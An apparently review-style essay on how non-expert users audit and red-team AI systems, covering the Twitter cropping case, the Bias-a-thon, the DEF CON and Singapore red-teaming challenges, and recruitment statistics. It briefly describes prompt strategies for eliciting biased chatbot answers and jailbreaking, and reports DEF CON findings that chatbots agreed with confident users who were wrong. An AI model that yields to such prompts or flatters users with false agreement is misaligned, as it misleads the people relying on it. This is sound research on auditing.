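# AI auditing and red-teaming by non-expert users: who takes part, how interfaces shape what they find, and how to judge the results

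## What it means for ordinary users to audit a generative model

Auditing an AI system means testing it repeatedly with chosen inputs to learn how it behaves and whom it may harm. Red-teaming is auditing in which the tester deliberately tries to make the system fail, although *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that some companies use the term when they simply ask users to evaluate a product. A generative model is an AI system that produces new text, images or other material in response to an input, usually a written prompt. The target model is the one being tested, a probe is an input the tester sends it, and a finding is a report of a failure, with evidence and an explanation of the harm.

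Experts still do most audits: researchers, activists, government agencies and companies' own staff. A non-expert auditor is someone with no training in machine learning, security or auditing who probes a model. That person may well know things the experts do not, such as a minority language or what daily life in a wheelchair is like.

In a user-driven audit, users start and run the testing themselves, often on social media. In a user-engaged audit, an organisation or research team sets up the testing and invites users to join. User-engaged audits range from those where the company fixes every task and pays a crowd to complete it to those where users decide for themselves what to look into. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 practitioners (people at companies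 who receive findings and decide what to do about them) from nine technology firms. The practitioners wanted to learn how users experience a failure, to cover their own teams' blind spots, and to get evidence from users that would help them argue for fairness work inside their own companies.

### The Twitter cropping case

One of the clearest examples of a user-driven audit concerns a non-generative system, the algorithm that Twitter used from 2018 to crop the pictures people posted. Twitter's engineers had trained it on recordings of where people look. It scored each region of a picture by how likely people were to look there first, and centred the crop on the highest-scoring region.

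In September 2020 a Twitter user named Madland posted a screenshot of a Zoom call to show that Zoom had trouble recognising a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. Madland flipped the picture left to right and posted it again, with the same result. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. To check whether McConnell's red tie explained this, someone swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Users then varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs.

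Twitter had tested the algorithm for bias before launch. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff put two faces from different groups into one image, recorded which face the algorithm preferred, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. They saw no racial or gender bias. After the outcry, the company ran a larger test. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports a 4% departure from an even split in favor of white people over Black people. The departure was 7% among women and 2% among men.

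According to Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, the first test missed this because users handled the system in ways the team had not foreseen. The test may also have been too small. In 200 trials with an even split, chance alone moves the result by about 3.5 percentage points (one standard error, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200)). If the 4% means four percentage points, a test of that size would miss the gap about four times in five.

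The users did not get everything right, either. Some had posted cases in which the algorithm favoured men, but on the larger dataset it favoured women by 8%. Others had seen it crop to a woman's chest or legs. Twitter checked 100 images per group and found that about three in each hundred were cropped away from the head, mostly to something like the number on a sports jersey. Twitter was assessing its own product on a fairly small sample, although it released the code. Still, the episode suggests that users were good at noticing where to look, but that it took a larger and more systematic test to establish how big each problem was and in which direction it ran.

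Twitter concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures, and it began to show photos of standard shape in full. It then opened its cropping algorithm to a user-engaged audit. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) invited anyone with an account on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to look for further harms between 30 July and 6 August 2021. Entrants received the model and the cropping code. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the winner showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger, feminine and lighter-skinned faces. Other prizewinners found that it rarely selected people with white hair and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes and emojis with lighter skin. Some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning, but the contest hardly suited people with no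 technical skill because the judges graded code as well as argument.

AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* was less enthusiastic about the exercise. Twitter had opened up a relatively unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures, and five winners shared $7,000. The same exercise would have been more significant for the algorithm that orders the timeline.

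### Everyday algorithm auditing

Shen and colleagues called what had happened on Twitter "everyday algorithm auditing", in which users detect, investigate and try to understand harmful machine behaviour during ordinary use. They collected 15 cases, from image search to credit cards, and studied four closely. In their account, an everyday audit starts when someone comes across a problem. That person tells others, people form and test explanations, and in the best case somebody fixes the system. Many audits stop before the last step, and some move back and forth between steps.

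One explanation for why experts miss harms is that many appear, or look like harms, only in a particular setting. A product team spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, but learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches", because nobody on the team had thought to check for that.

Everyday auditors can have technical expertise. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, began a well-known audit of online advertising after a casual search for her own name brought up an advertisement suggesting she had an arrest record. Shen and colleagues therefore treat everyday audits as varying in technical expertise, in how much users work together, and in how much outsiders organise the audit.

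Two of the four close studies suggest that publicity is a poor guide to whether an audit was correct. Business owners on Yelp suspected that the site hid good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They argued about it on Yelp's own forums, and nearly 700 lawsuits followed, but the owners never proved the bias and the suits failed. Booking.com users found that a hotel still scored 2.5 out of 10 when they gave it the lowest mark on every item. They were right, but they had no way to talk to one another on the site and hardly anyone noticed, although the company eventually changed its scale.

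Shen and colleagues also distinguish instance-based from comparison-based auditing. In instance-based auditing, a single output is enough to show harm. When Google Photos labelled Black people as "gorillas", the harm was clear without counting how often it happened. In comparison-based auditing, the harm lies in a pattern, so the auditor has to compare many cases. Sweeney, for example, had to search for many names before she could draw any conclusion about discrimination.

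The researchers began with prominent cases they already knew and found others by searching news and social media. These cases show that users can find what experts miss, but they cannot show how often users fail to notice a harm they encounter or raise a false alarm.

### What generative models change

The cropping algorithm only chose a point in a picture, and anyone could repeat someone else's test and expect the same result. Generative models are harder to audit in several ways.

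The possible inputs to a generative model are endless, and people use the same model to write bedtime stories and slide decks. Motahhare Eslami, a Carnegie Mellon researcher whom the university's Block Center interviewed for *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems*, argues that a small group of experts can no longer audit such systems alone, and that everyday users are effective auditors because they are experts in how people use these systems. This seems right, but a thousand users who all try the same few topics add little to an audit's coverage, which is the range of possible failures, topics and affected groups it has tested.

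An image model also usually produces two different sets of pictures when given the same prompt twice, so one clean result proves little. Suppose a model produces a certain demeaning image one time in ten. An auditor who looks at eight images will miss it 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). An auditor can just as easily mistake one accidental odd picture for a pattern, so claiming a pattern requires a comparison.

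Finally, auditors of generative models have no correct answers to check outputs against, whereas Twitter could at least measure cropping against an even split. In a preliminary study for *WeAudit*, a participant looked at the images for the prompt "fashion" and imagined that some people would say they were about fashion, others that they showed only white women, and others that the women looked unhealthy. Harm also depends on how an image is used, since one that is harmless in a private joke may do damage in a school textbook.

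### Sensemaking

An auditor sorting through many variable outputs has much the same problem as an intelligence analyst sorting through many reports, and researchers on user auditing have borrowed the theory of sensemaking from intelligence analysis. Sensemaking is the cycle of gathering examples, grouping them, forming an explanation and looking for more evidence. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, of the Palo Alto Research Center, published the most influential model of it in 2005, drawing on studies of how analysts work.

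Pirolli (2006), in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, describes two connected loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches for information, filters it, reads it and extracts what matters. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst builds a mental model and revises it until it fits the evidence. *Iceberg Sensemaking* (2022) lists the stages that material passes through, from outside sources to a "shoebox" of possibly relevant items, an evidence file, a schema (an organised grouping), a hypothesis and a presentation. For someone auditing an image model, the shoebox would be the images worth a second look, and the evidence file those that seem wrong. The schema might be "pictures of poor people all have the same clothes", the hypothesis a guess about what triggers this, and the presentation the finding itself.

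An auditor can form a theory from an odd output, or go back to the model with a theory and look for particular outputs. Searching with a theory in mind risks confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence that agrees with what one already believes. The swap of ties on Twitter was a good test because the result could have contradicted the theory. Rojo, in *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, summarises Pirolli and Card's view that tools could reduce the effort of scanning, widen the set of hypotheses, and draw attention to evidence that does not fit.

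The stage model is a simplification. In *Characterizing the intelligence analysis process through a longitudinal field study*, Kang and Stasko (2014) followed three teams of trainee analysts for ten weeks and found that collecting, analysing and writing overlapped so much that it was often unclear which phase a team was in. It is safer to treat the stages as kinds of work than as steps in a fixed order.

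### Six activities in a user audit

In *WeAudit*, also the name of a web system for auditing image models, Deng and colleagues adapted the two loops to user audits and divided the work into six activities: exploring, inspecting, reflecting, reporting, discussing and verifying. The first four form a loop of investigation, and the last four form a loop of deliberation. Deliberation includes reflecting and reporting because what one person has thought through and written down gives others something to discuss.

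A probe from their user study shows the steps. An auditor explored by asking the model for images of "Pakistani people" and inspected the results, which seemed fine. The auditor then compared them with images of "Indian people" and saw that the pictures of Pakistani people were of clearly worse quality. After reflecting on whether the difference mattered and to whom, the auditor reported that it was unfair to "people like me who come from Pakistan".

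At that point the finding is one person's judgement about a few pictures. In discussion, another auditor might generate a second batch to see whether the gap persists, try "Bangladeshi people", or object that poor image quality harms nobody. Other people then verify the report by judging whether it is clear and whether they can understand why its author sees a harm. They do not have to share the author's view, which matters when few of them belong to the harmed group. Either step can lead the auditor to explore again.

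### Mental effort

All six activities take effort, and a tired auditor stops looking carefully. Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task and its interface demand. Russell, Stefik and colleagues (1993) observed in *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* that people choose and change how they represent information so that working with it takes less effort. If an auditor has to remember the last eight images while looking at the next eight, a different screen layout would remove that work.

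The standard way to measure workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) describes it as the de facto method for asking people how hard a task was, and researchers often use it to compare tools. People rate six items: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The overall score is a weighted average of these ratings. To set the weights, each person goes through all 15 possible pairs of items and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. An item's weight is the number of times the person picked it, and the score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. For example, a mental demand rating of 80 out of 100 with the maximum weight of 5 adds about 27 points. Many studies leave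 out the weights and average the ratings.

NASA-TLX measures how a task felt, so its scores need careful interpretation in auditing. A low score may mean that the interface removed pointless work, or that the auditor only glanced at the pictures. Auditors' ratings of their own performance are especially unreliable, since someone who overlooked every harm may feel that the session went very well.

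### Who or what produces a finding

The Pakistani example suggests that an audit's findings depend on the person and the interface as well as the model. The model produced the poorer images, but the auditor saw nothing wrong until the interface showed a second set beside them. Even then, a person with no tie to Pakistan might have missed the difference.

One anecdote cannot establish that, and the auditor might have spotted the gap eventually on any screen. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) hints at the same effect. Participants who tested a sentiment classifier received 13 topics at the start, and as a result they did not explore openly. The claim is at least easy to test. If it is false, different people who probe the same model should report much the same failures, and changing the instructions or screen layout should affect how quickly they work but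 not what they find.

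## Choosing the auditors: technical skill, subject knowledge and lived experience

If an audit's findings depend on who carries it out, an organisation has to think about whom to recruit. Three kinds of expertise can help. Technical expertise means knowing how models work and how to test them. Subject-matter expertise means knowing a field, such as medicine or religious history, well enough to recognise a false or one-sided answer. Lived experience is what people learn from their own lives, such as by belonging to a minority or caring for a disabled relative. A non-expert auditor lacks technical expertise but may have plenty of the other two.

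To find a failure, an auditor has to enter a probe that triggers it and then recognise that something is wrong with the output. If 10% of auditors would think of a suitable probe and 20% of those would notice the problem, only 2% would find the failure. Technical skill mainly helps auditors trigger failures and work out their causes, while subject knowledge mainly helps them recognise failures. Lived experience seems to help with both triggering and recognising them.

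### How experience guides a search

The most detailed evidence on lived experience comes from *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* by DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022). They studied image search, which is not generative, with 23 people. In an hour-long interview, each person thought aloud while using Google Images. Participants started with searches whose results the researchers already considered biased, such as a librarian (mostly white women) or a wedding (mostly Western and Christian), and then made up their own. Over the next 14 days, 22 of them kept a diary of harmful behaviour they came across or went looking for, and sent in 160 reports. Groups of three to five people then discussed some of the reports in four workshops.

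Participants often took ideas for searches from their own lives. One searched for "gamer" after conversations with a partner about how male the video game community is. Another thought of the film *The Help*, in which Black women work as maids, and searched for "image of a maid". Experience also affected what people noticed in the results. A plus-size participant noticed that pictures of a "group of people" included no larger bodies. In another workshop, participants looked at images of disability, which mostly showed canes and wheelchairs. Someone with an autistic child in the family explained how such results could mislead relatives looking up symptoms.

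Participants also drew on second-hand experience. Eleven referred to their own identity, eleven to people they knew, and twelve to news or other media. This makes recruitment a little easier, because someone close to the people a problem affects may be able to spot it without being affected themselves.

Experience can also mislead. Some participants chose a search because they expected a certain bias, then concluded, on little or no evidence, that they had found it. Of two people who searched for "beautiful woman", one thought that every race was represented and the other saw nobody with a different skin tone, though they may have seen slightly different pictures. Seven participants treated the results as evidence about the world, which leads an auditor to mistake stereotypes for facts. One of them saw mostly women in the pictures of an occupation and decided that it must be a mostly female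 field.

DeVos and colleagues show that people use their experience, and the participants' own explanations make this fairly convincing. But they did not compare people with and without the relevant experience on the same search, so they cannot say how much more those with it would find.

They invited every man who filled in the screening form but still ended up with half as many men as women, and no volunteer described themselves as "very conservative". An open call for people to look for bias seems to attract those who already care about it, and a panel like that could easily miss a failure that mainly bothers everyone else.

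### Identity and judgements of harm

A much larger experiment measured whether people from marginalised groups judge biased outputs more severely. In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed 2,179 people in the United States four sets of image-search results each. One set was neutral and showed flowers or trees. The others showed only men (for "doctor" or "professor style"), only heterosexual couples (for "weddings" or "romantic couples"), or only white people (for "babies" or "CEO"). Participants rated how harmful each set was on a seven-point scale.

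The table gives the odds of a higher harm rating for members of a group, compared with people outside it, after adjusting for the other factors in the researchers' model. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Rater belongs to a marginalised | Only men shown | Only heterosexual couples shown | Only white people shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| gender | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| sexual orientation | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
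| race | 0.9 (no clear difference) | 0.8 | 1.0 (no clear difference) |

The row for sexual orientation fits the idea that people are most alert to bias against their own group, since its largest value is for pictures of heterosexual couples. The row for gender fits less well, because people of marginalised genders reacted almost as strongly to all-white pictures as to all-male ones. That looks more like a general readiness to take bias seriously.

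The result for race is harder to explain. The raw figures show no effect of race, as 63% of people from marginalised races rated the all-white pictures as harmful, against 66% of everyone else. The model also shows no effect, but it includes experience of discrimination, which might absorb part of any effect of race. Kingsley and colleagues suggest that public discussion of racism may have made people of all races alert to it, but they call this speculative.

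Harm ratings were higher among people who experienced discrimination more often and among those with friends or family of a marginalised gender or sexual orientation. The researchers suggest recruiting such people as "allies", so that the targets of offensive outputs do not have to do all the reviewing. Feeling familiar with algorithms made no difference to the ratings.

Participants rated pictures that the researchers had already found, so the experiment tests recognition but not search. A high rating is also not necessarily correct. The published models exclude the pictures of flowers and trees, so someone who called every picture harmful would look like an excellent auditor.

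The written explanations show how people overlook harms. The researchers sampled 108 comments from people who saw no harm. In 31 of them, the writer said the pictures were diverse enough, often having thought only about race. One person excused the heterosexual weddings because the couples came from several races.

Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, found similar gaps when they asked 110 people to judge 13 government systems used for purposes such as allocating housing and detecting immigration fraud. The systems were not generative, and participants did not test them. Each participant read short descriptions of up to three systems and chose from a list the groups that each system might harm. In 81.5% of responses, they chose at least one group that the researchers also considered at risk, which is fairly easy when people can choose several. On average, they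 chose only 51.6% of the groups the researchers expected.

Participants overlooked some characteristics more often than others. Where the researchers considered race or national origin relevant, participants named it at least 86% of the time, compared with 50% for gender, 43% for age and 29% for parental status. These figures depend on the researchers' own judgement of what was relevant. The researchers counted any mention of veterans or sexual orientation as a false positive for every system, but some of the participants who named them may have had a point.

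Jackson and colleagues also found that gender, age, income, education and minority status did not predict how risky people thought a system was. With 110 people, they could have missed a moderate effect, so their result does not rule out the differences that Kingsley and colleagues found among 2,179. Both studies suggest that identity is only a rough guide to what a particular person will notice. An organisation that recruits one woman or one disabled person therefore can't expect that person to notice everything others in the same group would.

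### Technical skill and the Bias-a-thon

Auditors can rarely tell from lived experience why a system behaved as it did. Only 84 of the 160 diary reports that DeVos and colleagues collected contained any sign that an algorithm was responsible. In one workshop, a participant wondered whether a set of earring pictures came from a shop's advertisement. Another group could not judge a complaint about YouTube's recommendations without knowing the user's age, gender and search history. Someone with technical training would probably have recorded these details at the time.

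Technically skilled auditors can also use methods that ordinary users would never try, such as having an algorithm compute an input that gets past a model's safeguards. The Bias-a-thon, a three-week competition at Penn State University in autumn 2023, shows what people can find without such methods. Staff and students tried to get biased answers from public AI tools of their choice. Guo, Venkit and colleagues report in *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* that 52 participants submitted 75 valid prompts. Participants included a screenshot and an explanation of the bias with each prompt, and they used ChatGPT for more than three quarters of them.

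The researchers later interviewed nine participants about their methods. One had made a model choose between a 20-year-old and a 67-year-old for a data analysis task. Another had guessed that the training data would contain little about gay people, asked for ten love stories, and got ten heterosexual ones. A third, who had a master's degree in religious studies, recommended asking about subjects you know well, because you can then tell when the model gives only one side. This is one person's advice, and Guo and colleagues did not test whether people with subject knowledge find more failures than people without it.

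The participants had more technical background than the term "non-expert" suggests. Five of the nine interviewees worked or studied in computer science, informatics, cybersecurity or human-computer interaction.

To test whether the biases were accidental, the researchers dropped nine of the 75 prompts, partly for low quality, and ran each of the other 66 prompts 20 times on each of nine models, with varying settings. They counted 53 prompts as reproducible, which is 80% of those they re-ran and 71% of all 75.

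The test was lenient. For 31 of the prompts, which asked for free text such as a story, one biased output from any of the nine models was enough to pass. An AI model judged which outputs were biased. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless outputs, a prompt that never produced bias would still pass 84% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.84).

The researchers turned the other 35 prompts into puzzles with two possible answers. A prompt passed if any model favoured one answer more than 70% of the time, whichever answer it was. One participant had complained that a model read an ambiguous "he" as the doctor and not the nurse. Under this rule, a model that always chose the nurse would count as reproducing the complaint. The 80% therefore shows that most of the prompts can produce a lopsided or biased answer from at least one model, but it is weak evidence of how often the original complaint was right.

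Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* reports that everyday users' strategies were "just as effective" as expert ones at producing biased answers. (Jailbreaking means getting round a model's safeguards.) But the study it describes had no expert group, and the researchers didn't run expert prompts on the same models to compare success rates. The research paper has a diagram showing which strategies appear both among the participants and in the published literature. Its discussion calls the lay strategies "equally effective" but gives no figures to support this.

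The announcement also quotes Amulya Yadav, who organised the competition, as saying that it revealed "a completely fresh set of biases". Yadav cites a winning entry in which models judged people with clear skin more trustworthy than people with acne. But the paper, which Yadav co-wrote, expresses regret that the reproducible biases still concerned areas such as professions, crime and hiring, where researchers have reported bias for years.

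Yadav argues more convincingly in the same announcement that ordinary people type plain questions. These show what most users are likely to run into, while a technical attack shows what a determined person can make a model do. A company would want to know both, so which group is better depends on what the audit is for.

### Younger and older auditors

Most user audits recruit working-age adults, but two groups of researchers have worked with people outside that range. In *Learning AI Auditing*, Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues (2025) ran a two-week summer workshop with 14 teenagers aged 14 and 15. The teenagers audited the image model in Effect House, TikTok's tool for making filters, which redraws a person's photograph to match a written prompt. One found that, given a photograph of a Black woman, the model produced a white woman for "tennis player" and a Black man for "basketball player".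 The group then tested whether the model reinforced gender and race stereotypes about occupations, using four prompts for each of 25 occupations on 12 photographs, for a total of 1,200 tests.

The teenagers drew on their own knowledge to choose occupations, including rapper and nail technician, which the researchers had not seen in any expert audit. Five of the six small groups also reported that the model changed people's ages, for example by making presidents and senators look older. Age was not part of the hypothesis, and the researchers knew of no other audit of bias in images that had examined it.

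Adults might also have noticed the changes in age. The researchers coded all 1,200 outputs themselves and found that apparent age changed in 47% of them and apparent race in only 13%, so age was hard to overlook. All but one of the teenagers came from marginalised racial backgrounds, yet only two of the six groups reported on race, although it was part of the hypothesis. They may have reported the larger effect, which would be sensible, but this is another case in which the auditors' identity did not determine what they found.

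The teenagers' figures mostly agreed with the researchers'. Two teenagers judged that 92% of the carpenters were men, against the researchers' 94%. The gap was larger for priests, where one group reported 100% men and the researchers 83%. Some of these judgements were difficult even for the researchers, who agreed with one another on only about half the images when they tried to code changes in skin complexion, and had to drop that category. Both sides looked at the same images, so the agreement shows that the teenagers could analyse a set of outputs, but not whether a second group of teenagers would have collected the same ones.

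The teenagers also had a lot of help. The facilitators worded the final hypothesis and supplied the photographs, and the teenagers had spent the previous week practising on one another's filters.

At the other end of the age range, *Empowering Older Adults as Active Participants in AI Bias Mitigation* (Hu and Moffatt, 2026) describes two workshops in which 22 people aged 65 and over looked for bias in Google Images and ChatGPT. Participants noticed that ChatGPT's advice on what to study at college stressed job prospects and neglected sports and skilled trades. Some wondered whether the bias they saw was their own. The findings are preliminary and include no counts. There was also no younger group for comparison, so the study cannot show what age itself contributed. The participants had strong digital skills, and many were well educated.

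The two projects show that people can pick up some technical habits quickly. One older adult proposed clearing ChatGPT's history and repeating a prompt, to see whether earlier questions had affected the answer. One teenager re-ran some tests at a stronger setting to see whether more faces changed gender. Another teenager objected that "older" was too subjective and suggested counting wrinkles and grey hair. It is probably easier to teach someone with relevant experience to run a fair test than to give a trained tester that experience.

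### How many people to recruit

Usability testing, in which people try out a product while its designers look for problems, offers a simple formula for the size of a panel. Suppose each auditor has a probability p of finding a particular failure. One auditor misses it with probability 1 − p, and n auditors all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

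1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 2% of people in a general panel would notice a failure, the panel needs 114 people for a 90% chance of finding it (1 − 0.98¹¹⁴ ≈ 0.90). That 2% could arise because 5% of the panel belong to the group that the failure harms, 40% of those people would notice it, and nobody else would (0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02). If the organisation recruited only from that group, it would need just five people, who would have a 92% chance of finding the failure, compared with 87% for four.

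If the group makes up 5% of the public, the organisation would have to screen about 100 people to find those five, although a short questionnaire costs far less than an audit session. It also has to know in advance which group to look for. But even if it recruited five people from each of ten groups, it would need only 50 auditors.

The formula assumes that auditors are independent, meaning that one person's success or failure doesn't change the odds of another's. Auditors recruited from the same place are not independent. Suppose a company tosses a coin to choose between two websites and recruits its whole panel from the one it picks. On one site 4% of users would notice the failure, and on the other nobody would. The average is still 2%, but 114 recruits now have only about a 50% chance of finding the failure, because half the time the company picks the wrong site. Auditors who all start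 from the same examples are not independent either.

The other assumption is that all auditors have an equal chance, which is never quite true. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to attack AI assistants for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, and a crowd that large is bound to include people of very different ability. But if a company draws its auditors at random from a large pool, only the average chance matters, and the figure of 114 still holds.

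Differences in skill can even save effort. If a tenth of the pool would find the failure 20% of the time and the rest never would, the average is again 2%, but a panel drawn only from the skilled tenth needs 11 people. Those people are hard to identify, though. A company that keeps inviting back its most successful auditors will get people good at finding the kinds of failure it already knows about.

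It is more dangerous to assume that all failures are equally likely to be noticed. A group of 114 people has a 90% chance of finding a failure that 2% of people would notice, but only a 44% chance of finding one that 0.5% would notice. The number of people an organisation needs depends on the rarest failure it cares about, and it cannot know beforehand what share of people would notice that failure.

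The assumption that nobody outside the group would notice is also too strong, at least for familiar kinds of bias. In the experiment by Kingsley and colleagues, 47% of people with a marginalised sexual orientation rated the pictures of heterosexual couples as harmful, but so did 28% of everyone else. At those rates, four people from the first group or eight from the second would give a 90% chance that someone objects. This is a twofold difference, compared with more than twentyfold in the worked example. The group's advantage may be larger for harms that outsiders know little about, or when auditors have to think up their own searches, which Kingsley and colleagues did not ask them to do.

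A sensible audit would therefore include a few people from each group the model seems likely to harm, along with a larger general panel recruited through several routes. The general panel is inefficient at finding any particular failure, but it gives some protection against harms to groups the organisers did not think of.

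## Setting the task: instructions, examples and rewards

Once an organisation has recruited its auditors, it has to tell them what to look for. In an open search, auditors look for any failure they think matters, and they can find harms that nobody at the organisation had thought of. In a directed search, the organisation names the failure, for instance by asking everyone to make a chatbot get a sum wrong. The results are easier to compare because the organisation knows how many people tried the same thing. Many audits fall between the two, with auditors seeing some examples or a list of harms and then searching as they like.

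### What examples do to beginners

Before building the WeAudit system, Deng and colleagues watched how beginners use examples. They recruited 11 people aged 18 to 80 through Craigslist and Nextdoor. Ten had never used an image generator. The researchers showed each person harmful pictures from earlier expert audits and explained what was wrong with them. Participants then thought aloud for 20 to 30 minutes while testing Stable Diffusion, an open image model. They continued for another 20 minutes with rough versions of three aids: two browser windows side by side, a sample audit report about an election, and a list of types of harm with an example of each.

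The examples helped people get started, but two participants read only the first few and mostly tried prompts based on those. This tendency to stay close to the first examples or suggestions one sees is called anchoring. Another participant feared that a list of harms would stifle creativity by pushing people into categories.

The researchers also interviewed seven practitioners whose companies were already using crowdsourcing platforms for this kind of testing. One had noticed that a small, fixed set of examples led users to carry out audits much like the examples. Another warned against steering users towards the development team's own assumptions.

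Only one of the 11 users drew on their own life without being told to. People in the image-search study by DeVos and colleagues did so much more readily, perhaps because they were testing a familiar tool and had two weeks of everyday life in which to think of searches. Once told to draw on their own lives, the 11 users found more to say. One tried places they had lived in, and another put hobbies into the prompts. Part of this improvement could have come from practice, since the study was small and had no comparison group. Still, the instruction takes only one sentence, so an organiser has little reason to leave it out.

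WeAudit offers 50 examples, three at a time and in random order. Each comes with a reason why the output may be harmful and a suggestion to think of similar harms to "you and people you care about". Someone who has already reported on race gets examples about other topics. Auditors can still copy the examples, but random selection gives them different ones to copy, so the panel as a whole should cover more ground.

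### Detecting anchoring

When auditors write probes similar to an example they were shown, they may have copied it or had the same idea independently. For instance, if the example shows a stereotyped secretary and many auditors then test occupations, occupations may simply be what most people think of first.

An organiser can test whether an example steers what people look for by assigning examples at random. Suppose 50 of 100 auditors see an example about a secretary. If 20 of them go on to test an occupation, compared with 10 of the other 50, the gap is 20 percentage points. The standard error is about 9 points (√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.09), so chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The organiser should count people rather than probes, because one enthusiast who sends in thirty probes about secretaries could otherwise inflate the result.

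If everyone saw the same examples, there is weaker evidence of whether the examples anchored them, but the order of each person's probes still helps. An auditor who begins close to an example and then moves away has used it as a starting point, while one who is still changing single words of it after half an hour is probably anchored. The organiser can also check whether people tested the harms at the top of a list much more than those at the bottom. If so, they may have stopped reading, as two of the WeAudit participants did. This check works properly only if each auditor sees the list in a different order.

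Some copying is useful, because ten people who vary the same example may find out how far a failure extends. But it would be a mistake to count their reports as ten independent discoveries.

### Large public exercises

Public red-teaming events have differed widely in their tasks and rewards. DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, held large ones in 2023 and 2024. The organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, gives the 2023 rules, and *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 event. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran two more and reported on them in the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) and the *Challenge Report* (2026).

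| Event | Participants | Time allowed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | 50 minutes each | Points from judges for 21 set challenges; a graphics card for each of the top three |
| DEF CON 2024 | 495 | Two days | Cash for reports of failures, later set at $50 or $500 |
| Singapore 2024, in person | 54 | Half a day | 3 points for a failure found with one prompt, 2 for two prompts, 1 for three; bonuses for range, number and originality |
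| Singapore 2026 | More than 80 | Three hours | Up to 450, 475 or 500 points per challenge, depending on difficulty, and fewer as more people solved it |

At DEF CON 2023, people tested chatbots from eight companies. Contestants had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 challenges, which left less than two and a half minutes for each if they attempted them all. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that they sent in 2,702 submissions. Judges accepted 76% of those that claimed faulty maths, 61% of those with false geography and 45% of those with legal misinformation. Contestants found it rather hard to make the chatbots break their own rules.

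These percentages measure how many submissions were accepted, not how often the models failed. Participants chose which of their 17,469 conversations to submit, and sent in about one in six. Participants can easily check a sum before submitting it, but it is much harder to be sure whether an answer implies that one group of people is worth less than another. A high acceptance rate may therefore mean that the models fail often, that people can easily recognise the failure, or both.

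OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints a summary of the organisers' analysis, which found that models tended to agree with users who sounded confident, even when the users were wrong. The organisers suggest that people could get false answers this way without trying to. The organisers could have missed this if they had kept only the scores and not the conversations.

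#### Singapore's two challenges

For the 2024 challenge on cultural bias, IMDA let the auditors, who were experts from nine countries in fields such as linguistics and sociology, help define the task. In two online workshops beforehand, the organisers asked them for at least ten examples of bias from their own countries and had them vote on which kinds mattered most. Indian participants added caste and Vietnamese participants pointed to prejudice against younger people, both of which an imported list of harms might well have left out.

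The instructions also told participants to write as an ordinary user would. The guide's example of what not to do was a request for a story about a woman who fails at work "because women are just not as capable as men". Its example of a better prompt was a question from someone unsure whether to keep a colleague who may soon become pregnant. A model that writes the story mostly shows that it follows instructions, whereas the question is closer to how bias would come up in an office.

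Annotators accepted about 60% of the outputs that the experts flagged (1,335 of 2,209). Another 308 people took part online over 12 days in December, and annotators accepted about the same share of their flagged outputs (1,887 of 3,104). At the in-person event, 69% of the accepted failures were in regional languages and 31% in English, although IMDA notes that the participants' language skills influenced this split.

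Participants needed only one prompt for 86.1% of the accepted failures, and IMDA seems right to conclude that it is not difficult to get a biased answer that way. But participants earned three times as much for a failure found with one prompt as for one that took three, and the organisers urged them not to go beyond three. The figure therefore does not show how much bias appears only in longer conversations. IMDA favoured short exchanges because it wanted to turn the results into a benchmark of single questions.

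The bonuses probably affected the results too. Participants got extra points for finding failures in several categories, and each of the four main categories ended up with between 19% and 26% of the accepted failures. People seeking this bonus will spread their attempts across categories whether or not the models are equally weak in all of them. It would therefore be safer not to use the breakdown to judge where safeguards need strengthening, although IMDA suggests that developers could do so.

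Some quick successes may not have shown bias. A few prompts made the model choose which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime, and IMDA observed that a model may just pick whichever group comes first. IMDA proposed swapping the order to check, but the rules did not reward participants for doing so.

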